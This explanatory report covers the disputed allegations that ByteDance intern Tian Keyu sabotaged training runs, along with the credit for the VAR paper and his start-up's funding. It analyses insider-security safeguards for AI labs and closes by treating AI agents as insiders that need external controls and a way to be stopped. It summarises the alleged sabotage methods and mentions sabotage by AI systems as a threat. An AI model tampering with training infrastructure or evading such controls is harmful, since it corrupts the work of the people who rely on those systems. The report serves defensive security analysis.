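The colleagues say Tian packaged the program so that the engineers who installed it could not see how it worked, and that it added the word "City" before every prompt. They believe he added the word so that nobody who tried the same prompt on PixArt would notice the resemblance. Testers had wondered why the outlines of buildings kept appearing in the background. The colleagues also say that the real model was training badly, with serious problems in its loss, and that the team spent months rebuilding the work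 that became Infinity.

字母榜 reports that they also allege serious fabrication in the prize-winning research. That doesn't follow from what they describe, because the paper covers images generated from ImageNet categories and mentions text-to-image generation only as ongoing work. If the PixArt allegation is true, Tian deceived his own team about a later project, which would be a good reason to check his other results carefully. Outsiders can already check the paper's main results by downloading and testing the published models, which they cannot do with an internal demonstration.

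The allegation should be fairly easy to test if ByteDance kept the packaged program. Engineers could give PixArt the same requests with "City" in front and the same random starting values, and see whether the pictures match. No published report describes such a test, and no court is known to have ruled on this allegation or the colleagues' other accusations.

Tian had not publicly answered it by mid-October. 字母榜 notes that he talked about VAR's award on the podcast but did not address the doubts about the project. The colleagues published their full statement only after the interview came out, so we can infer little from his silence there.

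### Who deserves the credit?

The paper's five authors are, in order, Tian, Jiang Yi, Yuan Zehuan, Peng Bingyue and Wang Liwei. Jiang, who was responsible for the group's foundation models, is listed as "project lead". Yuan, who headed the group, and Wang, Tian's supervisor at Peking University, are the corresponding authors, the contacts for questions about the work.

Jiang makes a larger claim on his personal website, which Huxiu quotes: "I led the development of VAR from initial concept to implementation." This need not contradict the order of names, because the first author of a machine learning paper is usually the person who did most of the hands-on work, while a project lead may have set the direction, found the resources and supervised the experiments. But "initial concept" suggests that Jiang also claims a large part in the idea itself. Jiang, Yuan and Peng later co-wrote *Infinity*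 without Tian, which shows that the team could develop the method in his absence. It doesn't establish who first thought of predicting whole scales, but early notes and code records might.

### What the award was worth

Tian said on the podcast that he felt little joy at first, because he was facing the lawsuit and a public outcry. His first thought was that he might at least find a job. According to Huxiu, one AI company had made him an offer and later withdrew it.

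He founded a company instead. On 8 October 2026, 凤凰网科技 relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million. The valuation includes the new money, so the investors received a little under 15% of the company. 5Y Capital led the round, and IDG Capital joined. Both confirmed that they had invested but declined to comment further.

The company had about ten staff and no name or product. It is developing a world model, an AI system that predicts how objects move and surroundings change, for uses such as robots, self-driving cars and interactive video. Tian says the plan builds on his prize-winning paper. His team has made a vocabulary of 200,000 visual symbols, nearly 50 times the size of VAR's 4,096, and intends to train a model on 100 million hours of video. He says this will cut the cost of generating a second of video at least tenfold, and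 he plans to release the full model in 2027. Leiphone points out that nobody has publicly shown at scale that such a vocabulary can capture physical cause and effect over long stretches of video.

Huxiu argues that investors paid for the words "best paper, first author" and disregarded the rest. Other things probably raised the price too, including the popularity of world models. AMI Labs, a world-model company founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, had raised $1.03 billion in its first round. But Huxiu also reports that one fund Tian liked questioned him repeatedly about the ByteDance affair at their last meeting and then decided not to invest. Still, when the podcast's host asked whether the affair had made him better known, Tian agreed. He said the attention and the best paper award together were like a "double buff", a video game term for two bonuses at once.

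## What can AI labs learn from the case about insider security?

Work on lab security has concentrated on theft. A trained model's parameters, called weights, are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without paying to train it. The American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which deals "exclusively" with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND says that protecting a model from tampering also matters, but the study does not cover it.

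Unlike a thief, a saboteur doesn't have to take anything out of the lab. RAND points out that the largest models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor. A lab can also let staff use a model without letting them read its files. Monitoring copying and restricting file access wouldn't have helped ByteDance, because none of the accounts describe Tian taking a model. They differ over what he did to computations inside the cluster.

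Banerjee and Aarne (2026) deal directly with tampering in *AI Integrity*. They use the standard division of information security into confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping systems free of unauthorized changes) and availability (keeping systems running), and argue that AI integrity gets too little attention. In those terms, Tian admits to attacking availability, and his former colleagues allege that he attacked integrity too. Banerjee and Aarne think the market gives companies enough reason to protect availability, because outages cost revenue. That is less true of research runs, which don't serve customers.

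The paper rates attacks by insiders as "moderately likely" and lists personal grievances among the motives. It concentrates on poisoned training data and excludes bugs planted in training infrastructure, though it calls such attacks "quite plausible". It also describes a degraded model as fairly easy to detect, because performance tests and loss records reveal the damage. The colleagues' account suggests that detecting the damage may not be enough. By their account, the Goku team knew from May that its runs were failing but didn't find out why until the end of July.

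*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, mentions the ByteDance case. It concludes from limited information that even junior insiders could be a substantial threat, but it discusses the case under a heading about stolen intellectual property.

The lab commitments described in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) are mainly about what models might do. Sixteen companies agreed in Seoul in 2024 to assess the risks their models pose, including during training where appropriate, and Anthropic lists sabotage by AI systems inside the company as a potential threat. The paper also considers threats from people, warning that a "rogue human or AI model" could corrupt the code used to train later models.

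### When does a failure rate stop looking normal?

A lab can't investigate every crashed run as possible sabotage, so it needs to know how often runs crash without it. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs (about 21.2 million GPU-hours), Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or roughly one per 50,700 GPU-hours. Z Finance describes the Goku cluster as about a hundred machines with several hundred GPUs. If each machine had eight GPUs, a run on all 800 would fail about every 63 hours, or 2.6 days, at Meta's rate.

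字母榜 reports that the colleagues initially saw one stop every day or two, while Z Finance reports one every two or three days. At Meta's rate, a team would expect about five stops in a fortnight and would see seven or more by chance about 28% of the time. A stop every other day could therefore be normal variation, but the probability of a stop every day for a fortnight would be about one in a thousand.

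Later, according to the colleagues, runs could barely last two or three hours. At Meta's failure rate, a run has just under a 5% chance of failing within three hours, so the chance of five such failures in a row would be about one in five million.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* has newer figures for the company's own language models. The table converts each rate to an 800-GPU run, counting a month as 30 days. The two 9,600-GPU rows leave out restarts that engineers made to change code or data.

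| Run | GPUs | Period | Recorded | Expected interval on 800 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 interruptions | 2.6 days |
| ByteDance, model with over 70 billion parameters | 9,600 | 3 months | 155 incidents | 7 days |
| ByteDance, model with over 200 billion parameters | 9,600 | 1 month | 94 incidents | 3.8 days |
| ByteDance, smaller job | 1,000 | 10 days | 28 separate runs, some ended by engineers | 11 hours |

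The last row shows the risk of relying on Meta's figure alone. If Goku was as unstable as the job in that row, even daily stops would have been ordinary. The later rate is harder to explain as ordinary instability, because even at one stop every 11 hours, the odds of five consecutive failures within three hours would be about one in a thousand.

Such odds make bad luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't distinguish sabotage from other causes, such as a mistake in new code, which can crash every run that uses it. In one month of ByteDance's larger jobs, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* traced 41 of 62 illegal memory access errors to users' code rather than the machines. Goku was a new video project with its own software, so it may well have failed more often than an established language model. The GPU count is also a guess, and with 400 GPUs instead of 800, the normal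 interval between stops would double. The stop rates come from one side of the dispute, and they leave out the jumps in the loss that the colleagues also describe.

Interference is easier to spot in small jobs because they rarely fail otherwise. At Meta's failure rate, a job on 64 GPUs would fail about once a month. Tian says he stopped programs belonging to an intern, A. If A's jobs were that small, five stops in ten days would have stood out.

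A lab could use these rates to decide when to investigate. For example, if a run stopped three times as often as expected for a week, someone outside the team could check whether anyone had changed the software on the run's machines. This check would find honest mistakes as readily as sabotage.

### What each safeguard would have done

How useful a safeguard would have been depends on whose account is right. Much of the third column applies to ByteDance's account too, because ByteDance also accuses Tian of altering code.

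| Safeguard | If Tian only stopped A's jobs | If he altered software and files, as the colleagues allege | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can log in to machines or change them | Prevents it, unless his own work required the same rights | Prevents changes on machines outside his projects | Waiting for permission to help with someone else's job |
| Comparing software with a known good copy | Shows nothing | Reveals altered code when the next job starts | A new approved copy for every legitimate change |
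| Review of code changes | Shows nothing | Might catch the entry from March in the code archive, but not changes made directly on a machine | A colleague's time for each change |
| Access logs out of users' reach | Shows who stopped which jobs, including any that A stopped | Shows which account changed a file, and when | Very little |
| Reproducible runs | Shows that restarted jobs were undamaged | Exposes wrong results, but not who caused them | Slower training |
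| A fault investigation closed to possible suspects | Makes little difference | Keeps the search hidden from the person it concerns | Fewer people working on what is usually an ordinary fault |

Permissions would have blocked some of the methods the colleagues describe. According to 字母榜, they say that replacing the installed software required administrator rights. A lab can reserve those rights for a few engineers. It can also let everyone read shared files but let only the owner change them, so a group still needs just one copy of its data. But ownership rules would not have protected LlamaGen from a corrupted file that the colleagues say Tian himself supplied. They also would not have restrained A if, as Tian says, A had administrator rights. A lab also needs a record of every job an administrator stops and why.

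Checking a file against a good copy is quick. A program calculates a short string of characters, called a hash, from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. At an assumed gigabyte a second, hashing a 50-gigabyte file takes less than a minute. If Tian altered the weights of T5, as 字母榜 reports the colleagues allege, a comparison with the published version would have exposed the change in March. Z Finance instead reports that the damage was in T5's stored output. That output has no public original, so the team would have had to recalculate a sample and compare it with the stored version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend hashes for finished models too, along with digitally signed checkpoints, so that nobody can swap in a different model unnoticed.

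Approving each software copy is difficult because research code changes all the time. ByteDance counted 9,582 restarts in three months to adjust code or data, about 17% of all the incidents it recorded. If a person had to approve a new copy for each restart, there would be more than 100 approvals a day. Approval at that pace has to be mostly automatic, with human review for the few libraries that every run depends on.

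ByteRobust, the system described in the ByteDance paper, records code changes and can return a run to an earlier version of the code. In the company's two 9,600-GPU jobs, this resolved 26 of 300 incidents. Reverting code works for changes in the project's records, but if software were altered on the machine, engineers would also have to reinstall it from an approved copy.

Engineers can detect changes to a training run more easily if the run is reproducible. Restarting it from the same checkpoint with the same data in the same order should then produce identical numbers, and a difference means that something has changed. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Making a run reproducible therefore requires fixing the order, which often slows GPUs down because they can no longer add in whatever order is fastest.

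ByteRobust uses repetition to locate a bad machine. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. Engineers first divide them into six groups of four consecutive numbers and repeat part of the run on each group. The group with machines 12 to 15 gives wrong results. They then regroup the machines by the remainder after dividing each number by six, and the group with remainder 1 fails, which contains machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so it is the faulty one. The method relies on the fault appearing each time, and intermittent faults often don't. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of testing to find faulty GPUs.

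The system also removes suspect machines before anyone knows the cause, because leaving thousands of GPUs idle is expensive. This is sensible for broken hardware, but if someone has tampered with a machine, wiping it and returning it to use could destroy the evidence. Copying its software first would preserve that evidence at little cost.

The most damaging claim in the colleagues' story is that Tian sat in the debugging meetings and adapted to what he heard. Keeping an investigation closed could prevent this, and could also protect evidence. The colleagues say the team leader questioned Tian the day before anyone found the suspicious files in his directory, so whoever put them there had a night to delete them. A security team would normally copy the relevant directories before questioning anyone.

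Limiting every investigation to a few people would be a mistake, since most faults are ordinary and more people looking will find them faster. A lab could leave the repair work open to everyone and have two or three security staff look separately for signs of tampering once the failure rate passes a set limit. 凤凰网科技 similarly concludes from the case that a team sharing code and a cluster can't rely on trust alone for permissions, audits and tracing faults.

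### GPU allocation, interns and deterrence

All the accounts of Tian's motive involve GPUs. Whichever is true, unclear rules about who gets computing power gave people something to fight over.

Scheduling software can enforce GPU shares automatically. It should also let others borrow GPUs when their owner has nothing to run, so that they don't sit idle. If A had been entitled to 100 GPUs and was using 150, the software could have reclaimed 50 as soon as someone else needed them. Automatic enforcement would have removed the reason Tian gives for acting. He also says the team complained to its leader without result, which suggests that people need somewhere else to take such complaints. Neither measure would have protected LlamaGen in March, when its share of GPUs was too small to be much of a motive.

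Wu took the case as a sign that technology companies often give interns critical roles and urgently need firmer security. That is fair, but being an intern is a poor guide to who should have access. Tian had been at ByteDance for three years and ran a project on more than a thousand GPUs. According to Z Finance, LlamaGen's lead researcher and one of those leading the work on Goku's algorithms were also doctoral students on internships. Denying access to interns would have shut out the people whose work suffered as well as the man they accuse. It makes more sense to grant access by project and withdraw it when someone moves to other work. Senior staff are not necessarily safer. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

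Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* reported that ByteDance notified the intern's university and industry associations. Such notices can work faster than a lawsuit and may warn other employers. But they also spread one side's finding before a court has examined it, and a university can't check that finding without access to the company's logs. Other labs learned little that would help them, and a description of the weaknesses the intern used and how ByteDance closed them would have been more useful than his surname.

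杨 and Tech.co report measures against Tian, not changes to the cluster. ByteRobust is the clearest published sign of better controls at ByteDance. The company had used the system for more than a year when the paper describing it came out in October 2025, but the paper presents it as a response to hardware faults and coding mistakes.

The first-instance court awarded 500,000 yuan, enough to rent 800 GPUs for about 43 hours at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. That is little compensation if the colleagues are right about months of disruption. It is a large sum for an intern, but the prospect of a penalty matters less to someone who acts in anger, as Tian says he did, or who doesn't expect to be caught. Early detection would probably deter more people than a bigger award two years later.

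Loss of reputation is the other deterrent, and it has been weaker in this case than one might expect. 杨 quotes Tian as saying that the attention had certainly been good for his start-up, though he said that what he learned from the experience was the greater benefit.

### Is one disputed case enough to justify tighter controls?

This is a single case in a research team, and the facts are in dispute. ByteDance says its main models were unaffected, so the case doesn't show that an intern could have reached them. Research clusters may have looser rules than the systems that serve customers, partly because researchers are expected to experiment.

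Security controls can do more harm than they prevent. Suppose that 100 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day waiting for permissions. Over 250 working days, they lose 6,250 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work. Suppose also that one episode of sabotage takes up half the time of 30 engineers for two months, or two and a half years of one person's work. The permissions would then have to prevent more than one such episode a year to save more staff time than they use. Counting wasted GPU time would lower that threshold, but sabotage would still have to be fairly common.

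Safeguards that also catch honest errors would be useful whoever is right about Tian. ByteDance recorded more than 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs. Software comparisons, reliable logs and repeatable tests would help with many of those even if nobody ever sabotaged a run. Logs would be useful even if Tian's version is accepted, since they could show whether he stopped five jobs or more than five, and whether A was stopping other people's jobs. The case for closed investigations and strict approval rules depends much more on the colleagues being right.

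### AI agents with similar permissions

AI agents that write code and act on company systems now hold some of the permissions that Tian had. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat these agents like any other powerful insider, because a capable model can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control without being malicious. He wants limited privileges, tamper-proof records that people can read, and a way for an authorized person to stop a model in the middle of a task. He also argues that the controls must be outside the model and that no model should be the only check on its own work. The colleagues describe much the same weakness at ByteDance, where they say the person causing the faults was helping to investigate them. The comparison doesn't extend to deterrence, since a company can't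 sue an agent or report it to a university. But it can restrict an agent's permissions much more freely than a researcher's, and should need less justification for doing so.
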